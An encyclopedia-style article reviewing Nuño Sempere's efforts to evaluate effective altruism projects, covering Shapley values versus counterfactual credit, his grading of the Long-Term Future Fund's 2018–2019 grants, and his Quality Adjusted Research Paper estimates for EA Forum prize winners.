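# Nuño Sempere's evaluations of effective altruism grants and projects

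## Dividing credit for a joint result: counterfactuals and Shapley values

Between 2019 and 2022, the forecaster and researcher Nuño Sempere tried several ways of measuring what small charitable and research projects had achieved. He did most of this work at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit founded by Ozzie Gooen in 2019 to study forecasting and epistemics. By June 2022 QURI had received over $850,000 from two funders, according to the EA Forum entry *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*. Sempere also published on the forum, which is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

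The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collects donations and makes mostly small grants to reduce existential risk, many for AI safety work. Sempere once received one of its grants. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is another longtermist funder and is far larger.

Hardly anyone measured what small, speculative projects had achieved. A thorough evaluation can cost more than the project did, and a research post has no obvious unit of output. As Sempere complained in *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* (2021), people therefore chose between projects using intuition, the projects' links to a broader research agenda, or other rules of thumb.

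Anyone who tries to value such a project has to decide how to divide credit for the result between the funder who paid for it, the researcher who did the work, and perhaps a third person who supplied the idea. Sempere addressed this problem in an October 2019 forum post, *Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals*.

### What goes wrong with counterfactuals

Effective altruists usually measure an agent's counterfactual impact, which is the value of the world with the agent's action minus its value without it. This works well with one agent, but Sempere criticizes its use when there are several. His opening example comes from Rohin Shah.

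Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of utility. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors give to P, the world gains 15 units, and since P fails without either of them, each has a counterfactual impact of 15. Their impacts add up to 30, twice the actual gain. If Alice funds Q and Bob funds R, the world gains 20 units and each has a counterfactual impact of 10. So two donors who each want the larger counterfactual impact choose P, and together they produce 5 fewer units than if they had funded Q and R.

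The sum of counterfactual impacts can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time. We would have had calculus from either one without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Sempere gives an example involving harm with GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. Suppose ten people each replicate and release the model, and the first release alone does all the damage, 10 million units. The other nine would have caused the same damage without any one of them, so by this measure nobody is responsible for any of it. Dividing each counterfactual impact by the number of people involved would fix the case of Alice and Bob, but not these cases, where each impact is already zero.

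The first example shows less than it seems to, because Alice's counterfactual impact ranks her options correctly whether Bob funds P or R. If Bob will fund P regardless of what she does, she does the most good by joining him (15 in total, against 10 if she funds Q and leaves P half paid for). If Bob will fund R, she does the most good by funding Q. But comparing counterfactual impacts can't move the pair from 15 to 20, because neither of them can improve the total by switching alone. This is a coordination failure, which a different way of counting credit may or may not fix.

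### The Shapley value

Sempere's replacement comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with groups who produce something together. Take a function $v$ that gives, for every group of participants, the value which that group could produce by itself. Now let all the participants arrive one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the total rises on their arrival. A participant's Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order of arrival. In the notation of Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, with $n$ participants in all and $s$ of them in the group $S$:

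$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{S \ni i}\frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S)-v(S\setminus i)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which participant $i$ arrives at exactly the moment that completes $S$.

Alice and Bob can arrive at project P in two orders. In each, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 15, so averaging over both orders gives each of them 7.5. With projects Q and R, each gets 10. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus, because whoever arrives first adds all of it and the other adds nothing. In the GPT-2 example, each of the ten people gets minus 1 million. The shares always add up to the total.

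The Shapley formula also accounts for what people would otherwise have done. In Sempere's example, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on bednets, and this draws in $400,000 that the Gates Foundation would otherwise have spent on something half as good. Measured in dollars' worth of bednets, AMF alone would produce 1 million, Gates alone 200,000, and the two together 1.4 million. Sempere correctly calculates that AMF's share is 1.1 million and Gates's is 300,000, while their counterfactual impacts add up to 1.6 million. AMF's share includes some of the credit for attracting the Gates money, but not all of it.

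Sempere's account of the mathematics behind Shapley values is less reliable. Much of the Shapley value's appeal comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 theorem that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value that everyone produces together.
- Symmetry: two participants who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, or a game is multiplied by a number, the shares add or multiply in the same way.
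- Null player: someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

The null-player condition can't be derived from the other three, although Sempere wrote in 2019 that one could either assume it or derive it from them. Dividing the total equally, regardless of contribution, is efficient, symmetric and linear, but it gives a share to someone who did nothing. If Alice can produce 10 alone and Carol adds nothing to any group, equal division gives them 5 each, while the Shapley value gives Alice 10 and Carol 0. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues use equal division as their standard example of a rule that violates the null-player condition. Any fixed weighted average of the two rules also satisfies the other three conditions, so infinitely many rules do.

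He also glossed linearity as "order indifference", meaning that it does not matter who comes first, but linearity is about how values add up across separate games. The order in which people acted is already excluded before linearity applies, because $v$ depends only on who is in a group. Equal division ignores that order too. Sempere corrected both points in his follow-up, *Shapley Values II* (2020), which lists the null-player condition as a separate axiom and states linearity properly. Order indifference still matters to the 2019 post, because much of its argument depends on the idea and most of its problems come from it.

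An example about hiring contains a smaller error. An organisation has a job that would produce 100 units, and seven qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. Each applicant has a counterfactual impact of zero. Sempere gives the organisation a Shapley value of 85.71 and each applicant 2.38. But across the possible orders of joining, the organisation adds the full 100 units unless it joins first, so with $n$ applicants it gets $n/(n+1)$ of the value. With seven applicants, the organisation gets 87.5 and each applicant gets 1.79; Sempere's figures are correct for six. He guessed, without proof, that the general formula was $(n-1)/n$ for $n$ applicants. That would give the organisation nothing when there is one applicant, a case in which he correctly splits the value evenly. The formula is right if $n$ also counts the organisation. The error doesn't affect his conclusion that most of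 the credit goes to whoever created the job when good applicants are plentiful.

### Does maximising your own share maximise the total?

Sempere's most ambitious claim in *Shapley values* is that if each agent picks whatever gives the highest Shapley value per dollar, the agents together get the most good per dollar. In his example, twenty people can either join a project that needs all of them and produces 100 in total, or work alone and produce 10 each. If they maximize counterfactual impact, they all join, because each person's counterfactual impact in the joint project is 100, and the total is 100. Each person's Shapley value in the joint project is only 5, so they all work alone if they maximize that instead, and the total is 200.

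He supports the general claim with what he calls an informal proof. He treats every dollar as a separate agent and funds the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar first, which maximises the total. He then says that, by order indifference, people with whole budgets will end up with the same distribution. But this last step requires shares to stay the same when agents merge or split, which is a different property from order indifference, and the vaccination example in the same post (below) shows that they change.

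Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, gave a counterexample in the comments. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P and cannot get it back. Alice can complete P, which produces 15, or fund Q, which produces 10. Her Shapley share is 7.5 for P and 10 for Q. If she goes by Shapley value, she funds Q, which wastes Bob's money and produces 10 instead of 15. Ord thought that the Shapley value suits people who are deciding together, but that when the others have already committed, "the counterfactual value approach looks better". He suggested a hybrid that treats people who have already decided as part of the environment.

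One could similarly reply for Sempere that the theory doesn't require Alice to treat Bob's decision as still open, and another commenter made a version of this argument. If Bob's payment is fixed, he is no longer a player. Alice is the only player left, and a single player's Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact, so she compares 15 with 10 and completes P.

This gives the right answer, but Sempere can't easily accept it. Earlier in the same post he describes an Alice who waits until Bob has donated, treats his gift as given, and credits herself with all 15 units. He presents this as a mistake in which Alice takes Bob for a sucker, and he counts it as a virtue of the Shapley value that it leaves nobody in the background. Yet the Alice in the reply does the same calculation. In this case, shares that ignore who came first can't also guide the second donor well. Sempere himself is inconsistent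 about whether order matters. In *Shapley Values II* he considers a case of Derek Parfit's in which four people on a platform are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth steps on. If all five see the chance at once, Sempere gives them a fifth of the credit each. If the fifth person joins after seeing the other four, he gives that person nothing.

Sempere's considered answer to Ord was that Ord was reasoning as a causal decision theorist, who looks only at what an act will bring about from now on. Sempere prefers updateless, functional and timeless decision theories, in which one asks what policy to have, knowing that others may anticipate it. If Ord always tops up projects to which someone else has committed, anyone can steer his money by committing first to a favorite charity. This is a real drawback of Ord's policy, but it is an argument for sometimes letting P fail as a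 deterrent, and it applies only where the other donor is watching and would respond. If Bob paid without knowing about Alice, letting P fail would lose 5 units for no benefit.

There is another way to defend the claim, which Sempere uses on a different case of Parfit's. Four people are needed to save the hundred miners. You can be one of them, or you can go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself, in which case a fifth rescuer will take your place. A quarter of a hundred is 25, which is more than 10, so if credit is simply divided, you help save the miners and the ten people die. Sempere answers that your Shapley value is higher if you go elsewhere. He is right, since the numbers he tells readers to enter give 28 if you go and 26 if you stay. But he holds fixed what every smaller group could achieve and changes only the grand total, from 100 to 110, so the formula gives each of the five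 players a fifth of the difference. Calculating this way always favors the option with the larger total, which you could choose without calculating any shares.

The claim can fail even when everybody's decision is still open. Suppose the project in Sempere's example that needs all twenty people were worth 300 instead. If everyone joins, each person's share is 15 rather than the 10 they would get from working alone, and the total rises from 200 to 300. But if all twenty are working alone, the first to switch gives up 10 and gets nothing, because the other nineteen are missing, and the second does no better. Each is already maximising their own Shapley value, so the group stays at 200 unless somebody gets them all to move at once. Alice and Bob had the same difficulty under counterfactual impact. The Shapley value does not get people into a large project that is worth more than the sum of the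 alternatives, though it usefully discourages them from joining one that is worth less.

### Whom to count

Calculating a share of the credit requires a list of participants, and the answer can depend heavily on how one draws up the list. In Sempere's example, a small Indian state with 10 million inhabitants spends $60 million and vaccinates 30 percent of them. An NGO then spends $100,000 on reminders, and the rate rises to 35 percent. With two players, the government gets credit for 3.25 million vaccinations, at $18.46 each, and the NGO for 250,000, at $0.40 each.

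But "the government" includes a finance ministry, a health ministry, a state department and so on. If it consists of ten indispensable bodies, the extra 500,000 vaccinations need eleven parties, including the NGO. The NGO's share then drops to 45,454 people, at $2.20 each, even though neither its work nor the number of people vaccinated has changed.

Sempere found it somewhat reassuring that the NGO remained cheaper than the government under both groupings, and called this result robust. But it depends on the number of government bodies. With $k$ indispensable government bodies, the NGO's cost per vaccination is $0.20 × ($k$ + 1), while the government's never falls below about $17, so the NGO becomes more expensive at 85 bodies. Sempere mentions agencies, sub-agencies and sub-subagencies, so 85 seems possible.

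Dividing credit with Shapley values also raises the estimated cost of saving a life. If a donor's $5,000 saves one life, but a charity, an evaluator and a popular advocate were also necessary, the donor is credited with a quarter of a life. With a hundred necessary parties, the donor's share is a hundredth. Sempere recognised the danger that a charity that switches to Shapley values will look worse than one that still reports counterfactuals, and that a field with long chains of necessary helpers will look worse than a field with short ones.

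In *Shapley Values II* he turned this into a desirable condition for a rule, the "irrelevance of cabals", which says that a group should get the same credit whether it counts as one agent or as many. The Shapley value fails this condition, and he concluded that agents have an incentive to split up. That is true when all of them are necessary, but agents who can replace one another gain by merging. The seven applicants in his hiring example get 12.5 units in total, but they would get 50 if they formed a union and bargained as one.

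Sempere's one Shapley calculation for Open Philanthropy shows how much a funder's share depends on who is counted as a player. He imagined 500 possible projects, each worth 1 percent less than the one before. Open Philanthropy could fund 250 of them, and ten smaller foundations could fund 20 each. He put Open Philanthropy's share of the total impact at 7.89 percent, or 50 percent if it were the only funder and could pay for 450 projects. Neither figure can be right if funders are the only players. A sole funder would get 100 percent, because Shapley values add up to the total impact, and with eleven funders Open Philanthropy would get about 41 percent. Sempere may have got lower figures by also counting the people who carry out the projects.

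### Later doubts

Other readers of the 2019 post worried that Shapley values reward luck. One commenter described a party that spends a fortune on a project that will almost certainly be a waste, but someone else happens to save it. The Shapley value still gives the first party a good share of the credit. Sempere agreed and softened the post's statement of how confident he was. In the thread, he also described an example from a conversation with the same commenter, in which a bus driver drives off a cliff, Superman catches the bus and delivers it early, and the driver gets half the credit. He now thought that one should leave some agents out of the calculation, perhaps those with quite different goals, but he had no firm rule for which.

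*Shapley Values II* is more sober than the earlier post. Sempere adds another condition that the Shapley value does not meet, which is that credit should follow effort. Peter, who only tells Anna about a project and leaves her to supply all the money and labour, gets as much credit as Pamela, who tells Anna about a project and then does half of the work. Sempere also separates several uses that the earlier post had not distinguished, including coordinating a group, giving awards, punishing, and attributing a result after the fact. He thought the Shapley value was probably too unsophisticated for mainly social purposes such as awards and punishments.

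He still saw a practical use for Shapley values in bargaining between donors. In 2014 the charity evaluator GiveWell wanted the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity, to receive about $6 million, while a donor with $1 million to give would have liked it to receive up to $8 million. If GiveWell counted on the donor's gift, it would recommend that others give less, and the donor's million would not increase the charity's total. With two parties, the Shapley value gives each what they could achieve alone plus half the gain from cooperating. If the donor has no good alternative, half a million goes to the deworming charity and half a million to GiveWell's preferred use, which is the compromise GiveWell had reached. If the donor does have a good alternative, GiveWell's split was too harsh on the donor. The method works here because there are only two parties, both can still decide,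 and they can talk to each other.

David Manheim, another forum author, made a broader case in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, which was online by May 2023. He argued that effective altruists had become big enough for other funders to react to them, so they could no longer treat everyone else's spending as given. In his Covid vaccine example, three teams each have an independent 50 percent chance of success. Each team has a 12.5 percent chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5 percent, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 percent. Funders who value each team by its 12.5 percent chance may support none of them.

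One commenter replied that a funder who knows the other two teams will go ahead should use the 12.5 percent, and that teams with a common goal can agree on how many should try. He then gave a case in which the Shapley value does worse. Suppose success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The expected net gain is 2 with one or two teams and 1 with three. With three teams, each has a Shapley value of one third after costs. Because that is positive, all three go ahead, and the total is half of what it could have been. Vasco Grilo, who had corrected an earlier version of the calculation, objected that a positive share shows only that acting is better than doing nothing, and that the teams should compare it with their other options. He is right, but if the third team has no other good option, it still goes ahead and the total still falls.

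Another commenter argued that because the participants' Shapley values add up to the total, an altruist who maximises the sum has no need to divide it, while one who maximises a personal share may do harm. On this view, Shapley values are for assigning credit after the fact. Manheim conceded that they were "the wrong tool" and edited his post, but maintained that telling people to model counterfactuals better did nothing to solve the problem of cooperation. In his own later work, Sempere divided impact by the number of stakeholders in his estimates for forum posts, and he and his colleagues went back to counterfactual values for Open Philanthropy's grants.

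## Success against expectations: the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018–2019 grants

Dividing the credit for a result requires knowing how big the result was, but for most small longtermist grants, nobody had checked whether the project produced anything. Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, written in June 2021 at Ozzie Gooen's suggestion, graded how each grant in two of the fund's past rounds had turned out relative to expectations.

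Sempere picked the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019. Nick Beckstead had run the fund before then, and had given mostly to established organisations without explaining much. The next team, in which Oliver Habryka was prominent, made more grants, took more speculative bets and wrote more about its reasons. By the time Sempere evaluated them, the grantees had also had at least two years to produce something an outsider could see.

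Sempere briefly searched Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong (a forum about rationality and AI) for information on each grant, then gave it one of five grades. He worked alone and contacted few people, partly to keep costs down and partly because QURI wanted to know how well that approach would work.

| Grade | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
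| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. These presumably include two worth $90,000 that went to Gooen.

The 28 grants do not quite match the published records of EA Funds, the body that ran the LTFF. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) lists five grants worth $95,500, and EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 worth $875,150. The count reaches 28 only with two more projects, worth $48,000, that the managers recommended but private donors paid for. The total is then $1,018,650, which is $20,000 more than Sempere's, so he may have counted one item without including its amount. The difference is too small to affect the results.

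### The success rate

Sempere described the outcome as "a 30 to 40% success rate", but his table supports a higher number. Eleven of the 23 grants (48 percent) did as well as expected or better, and they received 41 percent of the money. Excluding the six grants he knew little about, the share rises to 11 of 17, or 65 percent. His figure most likely comes from 6 of 17 (35 percent), which counts only the grants that did better than expected.

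The success rate for all 23 grants is 48 percent if the six unknown grants all failed and 74 percent if they all succeeded. Sempere at first tended to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure. After following up on some grants, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand, so 48 percent is probably too low. But a lack of information is still some evidence of failure, since people tend to publicise their successes. If the unknown grants succeeded at about half the rate of the others, two of them succeeded and the overall rate is 57 percent.

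The unknown grants are a bigger problem when measured in dollars, perhaps mostly because of one grant. The largest grant in either round was an unrestricted $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. It is too large to fit under any of the four informative grades. The top grade totals $178,500, but $39,000 of that went to another grantee, discussed below. So unless the grant was one of the five Sempere left out, it makes up over half of the money in the "very little information" row. It is hard to find out through a web search what an organisation did with an unrestricted donation.

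### Expected by whom?

One reader asked whether Sempere meant the fund's expectations, his own at the time, or those for longtermist donations in general. He replied that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose given in the fund's rationale or something similarly valuable.

These grants are hard to judge against expectations because the rationales rarely said what a good result would be. In April 2019 the fund manager Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 for each of three independent AI safety researchers, because he found their research directions promising and had learned a lot from talking to them. An evaluator can check whether they published anything, but can hardly tell whether it was as good as Zhu expected. Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a PhD student working on how to measure an AI system's impact on its environment. According to EA Funds, Habryka thought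 such work very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, but he admired how Turner had gone about it and deferred to researchers who were more excited about it. If Turner produced an excellent impact measure, that would exceed Habryka's expectations for the research, but Habryka might still not consider it worth much.

A forum reader had once asked the managers for a follow-up plan that said what success would look like in each case. One manager answered that they didn't have the time, and that for now the fund would look at past results when people reapplied. This would miss anyone who gave up and didn't reapply.

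The word "expected" is also ambiguous. Suppose a fund makes ten grants, each with a one in ten chance of producing 100 units of value and otherwise producing nothing. Each grant has an expected value of 10 units, and on average nine of the ten fall short of it. If Sempere had compared outcomes with expected value in this sense, even an excellent fund that made long-shot bets should have scored badly. The 65 percent rate is easier to understand if "as expected" meant something like "did what it set out to do".

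Of the 17 informative grants, six did better than expected, five did as expected and six did worse. Another commenter took this near-even split as a sign that the fund was well calibrated. That seems fair, though a fund can have accurate expectations and still support mediocre projects.

### The two published cases

Sempere published his reasoning for only two grants. One was $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere calculated a cost of 7 cents per view, "assuming a grant a year", but two grants of $39,000 divided by the nine videos' 963,000 views come to 8 cents per view. Counting only the grant he was evaluating, the cost was 4 cents per view.

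He added that Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, which reduced the fund's Shapley share of the credit. If the fund, the Patreon supporters and Miles were all indispensable, each would get a third of the credit, and the fund's cost per view would rise from 8 cents to 24. He thought even 30 cents would be cheap. He graded the grant as more successful than expected, but noted that what matters is whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some broader change, and he had no evidence on that. Some evidence appeared in 2024, when a participant in a forum discussion said they knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to the videos.

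The other case was $50,000 for Kocherga, a community hub in Moscow for rationalists and effective altruists. Its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, told Sempere that the grant had kept the hub running until 2020, after which it supported itself. It had since moved to Zoom, where it held 8 to 12 events a week with about 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere found this hard to assess as a non-Russian, but graded the grant as successful as expected because the case for its impact looked much the same as three years earlier. The grade is reasonable, but it depends on the grantee's own report, which shows that the hub survived but not how much good it did.

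### Who did well

Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. Sempere thought this suggested a model in which people work for free at first and get paid once they've shown they can do the work. He said the model had tradeoffs. An obvious one is that it shuts out people who can't afford to work for free.

In the comments, Sempere wrote that individuals had done better than the few organisations, and that grants for conferences and workshops had generally succeeded. He thought that researchers whose projects did not visibly succeed seemed to have had vaguer plans. But he warned that he might be calling their plans vague because the projects had failed, and he had never seen the original applications. A colleague who had read all the evaluations found few real surprises, and thought that regular readers of the forums could have guessed most of the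 results. If so, either the fund could have predicted them too, or the grades partly reflect what Sempere already thought of the grantees.

### Too many failures, or too few?

Sempere was partly disappointed by the success rate, but he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving, the strategy of backing projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few big successes make up for the rest. One commenter's first reaction was that the results looked so positive that the fund could not be taking enough risk.

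Sempere found it odd to think better of a fund because more of its grants had failed. He said this would make sense if there were three kinds of projects: those that fail, those that reliably produce modest value, and rare ones that produce enormous value. Failures would then suggest that the fund had passed up the reliable projects for a mixture of the other two, which might be worth more on average. But he thought real projects were rarely so all-or-nothing. He considered it more likely that their impact follows a power law, with many small successes and a few huge ones, in which case a string of failures would reflect badly on the fund.

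The commenter replied that a fund might prefer projects that look typical and safe, and so systematically miss the outliers. If most of the value is in the outliers, such a fund could in principle do worse than a lottery among its applicants, although the commenter thought it implausible that the LTFF did. The commenter then conceded that their first reaction was probably mistaken, because the fraction of grants that beat expectations is not straightforwardly related to these concerns.

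That concession seems right. Someone else in the thread pointed out that a single grant could have produced 99 percent of the impact, even one that Sempere had graded as disappointing. Another reader wanted a separate grade for results far beyond expectations. Sempere agreed, and said that ignoring total value was one of the things he liked least about the post. Even with such a grade, two rounds are a small sample. If one grant in twenty is a hit, a fund that makes 23 grants has a 31 percent chance of getting no hits.

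### Keeping the grades private

Sempere wrote up every grant he graded and showed the document to some of the fund's current managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He considered five ways of publishing it:

- all the evaluations, including the negative ones
- all except the most embarrassing, plus the summary
- only the positive ones, plus the summary
- two evaluations, one of a fairly public figure and one of somebody who gave permission, plus the summary
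- the summary alone

He chose the fourth as the least risky. Most grantees had probably taken risky bets in good faith, and a bad public review could hurt them. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake might do disproportionate harm to the person it was about. But readers of the full document would have learned more and could have corrected his errors.

He asked forum users for their views. One said that criticism should depend on how much the evaluator knows. An evaluator who finds nothing after a quick search should write that it is unclear what happened, not that something went wrong, because the author of a missing book may have fallen ill. The same respondent thought it would still be fair to criticise a whole round if seven of its ten grants had left no trace. Others suggested letting each grantee veto publication, or removing names. Another worried that public reviews would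 discourage people from applying, especially to a speculative fund whose failures look like waste to outsiders.

These are good reasons for privacy, but both published cases were successes, so readers never saw what Sempere counted as a failure, and one reader complained that this made the success rate hard to interpret. He was less protective of organisations and public figures, whom he considered "fair game", and in 2021 he published shallow evaluations of longtermist organisations. The head of EA Funds welcomed the retrospective and raised the idea of paying $2,000 for any review that got enough votes on the forum, whatever its findings.

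### Later scrutiny of the fund

The LTFF changed substantially soon after its 2018–2019 grants. By spring 2021 it had a new chair and expected to spend $3–8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). In the year to March 2023 it made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million.

In 2023 Giving What We Can, which advises donors, reviewed how the LTFF chose its grants. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommends the LTFF as a top-rated fund, citing its strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and the lack of any clearly better option for reducing global catastrophic risks. It also criticises the fund's slow replies and the quantity and quality of its recorded reasoning. The reviewers spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning, and had limited information because the LTFF had not set itself up for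 evaluation. The review provides little evidence of what the grants achieved.

The sharpest public criticism concerned $100,000 that the fund gave a small company in July 2022 to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, found no sign of the game. Nicolae argued that the money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives, and called for a thorough evaluation of past grants.

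The grant's main evaluator, a fund manager, agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He pointed out that the fund had made it when money was unusually abundant, that most startups also produce nothing, and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of a good engineer's time. He wrote that donors who wanted rigour comparable to GiveWell's should not give to the LTFF. Another manager attributed the difference in rigour to grant size, since the fund's average grant was about $40,000 and GiveWell's was over $5 million.

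Under hits-based giving, one failure among hundreds of grants is expected, and Nicolae had picked this one because it was striking. But that defence works only if there are hits, and the thread showed how hard they are to identify. *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that makes paperclips, drew 450,000 players in 11 days. One participant knew of nobody who had decided to work on AI safety because of it. Another knew several people who had picked up safety ideas from it, and guessed that it was worth more than $100,000. Hits-based giving also does not answer the narrower objection that a fund that pays for a game should usually get one, even if nobody can predict whether it will be popular.

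Grantees sent the fund progress reports every six months, but these were not public evaluations. One manager agreed that the fund should publish more and said it had commissioned some evaluation work but was unhappy with the results.

The managers closed the LTFF in August 2026, mainly to concentrate on other work. Caleb Parikh explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that they retired the name because the track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, and a new team had not yet earned it. Lowe Lundin, who heads the fund's successor, reports in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) that the LTFF had by then made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. The 23 grants Sempere evaluated are less than 3 percent of that number. Lundin calls the old fund highly impactful, but cites the organisations and people that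 received their first funding from it rather than any grading of outcomes.

The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to return little or nothing. It plans quarterly reports that include an impact assessment, the first due before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* warns donors that the 2023 verdict does not apply to the new team, and Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) schedules a new evaluation for early 2027. Sempere allowed grants at least two years before evaluating them. The new fund's oldest grants will be only a few months old, so the evaluators will again have to look mostly at how the fund chooses its grants.

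## Putting research on one scale: a common unit and pairwise comparisons

Grading grants against expectations doesn't show how much they were worth. A helpful forum comment and the founding text of a new science can both do "as well as expected". In March 2021, three months before he graded the LTFF's grants, Sempere had tried to measure worth directly by estimating what each of the first ten posts to win the EA Forum Prize had achieved.

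### Quality Adjusted Research Papers

For this he made up a unit, the Quality Adjusted Research Paper (QARP). One thousandth of it is an mQARP. In *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* he set out the scale by example:

| Value | Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mQARPs | A thoughtful comment | A comment on the details of setting up a charity |
| 1 mQARP | A good blog post | A post on influence over short or long AI timelines |
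| 10 mQARPs | An excellent post | *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* |
| 100 mQARPs | A fairly valuable paper | *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* |
| 1 QARP | A particularly valuable paper | *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* |
| 10–100 QARPs | An agenda for research | The agenda of the Global Priorities Institute |
| 100–1,000+ QARPs | A foundational popular book | *Superintelligence* |
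| 1,000+ QARPs | A foundational research work | Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* |

The scale covers seven orders of magnitude. Sempere wanted the ratios between levels to be roughly right, but said this part was unfinished. One commenter thought the Goodhart paper, which classifies the ways a measure can fail once people start aiming at it, belonged a level higher because a version of it had won a $5,000 prize. The same commenter thought research agendas and popular books were placed too high. Sempere replied that others had also told him he had overvalued the agenda.

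For each post, he wrote down how it might have had an effect and, where he could, built a small model of the uncertain quantities. He then gave an interval meant to have an 80 percent chance of containing the true value. If a post reported on a project, he valued the project and the write-up separately. He divided each impact by the number of parties he considered necessary to achieve it.

| Item | Estimate |
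|---|---|
| 2017 donor lottery: the winner's grants | 500 to 4,000 mQARPs |
| 2017 donor lottery: the write-up | 50 to 250 mQARPs |
| 2018 review of AI alignment charities | 40 to 800 mQARPs |
| Analysis of companies' animal welfare pledges | 0 to 100 mQARPs |
| Critique of the climate charity Cool Earth | −5 to 20 mQARPs |
| A foundation's hiring round | −70 to −5 mQARPs |
| The hiring round: the write-up | 0 to 30 mQARPs |
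| EAGx Boston 2018, a conference | $100 to $350,000 in donations |

The hiring round shows why Sempere separated projects from write-ups. The Effective Altruism Foundation made two job offers, but one candidate declined and the other hire did not work out. He counted the time that staff and applicants spent as a loss, but other organisations used the write-up when they hired. (His summary table gives plus 5 as the upper end for the hiring round, probably because he dropped a minus sign.) For the conference, he called his interval "absurdly wide" and said this was because he had pulled too many numbers out of thin air.

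### What a charity review was worth

A forum author called Larks publishes a yearly review of AI safety organisations for donors. Sempere had private reasons to think that the 2018 edition had moved $100,000 to $1 million in donations. He split the credit equally among Larks, the donors and the charities. He also reduced his estimate of the impact by up to half, because some of the money might have gone to other AI safety organisations anyway.

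To convert dollars into mQARPs, Sempere looked at the organisation that Larks liked best. It had spent about $3 million on 12 papers and projects, each worth perhaps 50 to 250 mQARPs. At $250,000 per paper, the money Larks moved would pay for 0.4 to 4 papers, worth 20 to 1,000 mQARPs. A third of that is about 7 to 330 mQARPs. Sempere thought this was too low, because an organisation also trains researchers and learns from dead ends. He guessed that this other work was worth 2 to 20 times as much as the papers, and settled on 40 to 800 mQARPs for Larks. So at least two thirds of the value in his model comes from this other work, and he gave no evidence for the multiplier he used to estimate it.

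Sempere was surprised by how much work the papers took. He calculated that a person at an AI safety organisation produced 2 to 15 mQARPs a month. He had assumed 10 to 50 for new hires at ALLFED, a young organisation that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. He wondered whether his estimates were wrong or whether papers really were "terribly inefficient".

I would not put much weight on the $250,000 per paper, because it is the whole budget divided by the number of papers. If the papers are only between a twenty-first and a third of what the organisation produces, as he assumed, each one cost between $12,000 and $83,000. The comparison with ALLFED also depends on his decision not to adjust for cause. If a paper on AI safety is worth five times as much as an equally good paper on emergency food, most of the gap disappears.

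Misha Yagudin, a forecaster, noticed another odd result. In a donor lottery, people pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides where it all goes. The 2017 winner gave away $100,000, and Sempere valued these grants at 5 to 10 times as much as a review that had moved up to $1 million. Sempere agreed that this was weird, but replied that the review's impact was 100 to 2,000 mQARPs before dividing the credit, which is closer to the lottery's figure. This isn't a fair comparison, because he had already divided the credit for the lottery. He attributed the rest of the difference to the lottery money having gone to young organisations, the high cost of AI safety papers, and further error.

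### Doubts about the unit

Sempere normally calibrates his judgement by making many predictions and checking how often they come true. He couldn't do that here, because nobody observes how many QARPs a post was worth. He could only compare his intuitions with other people's.

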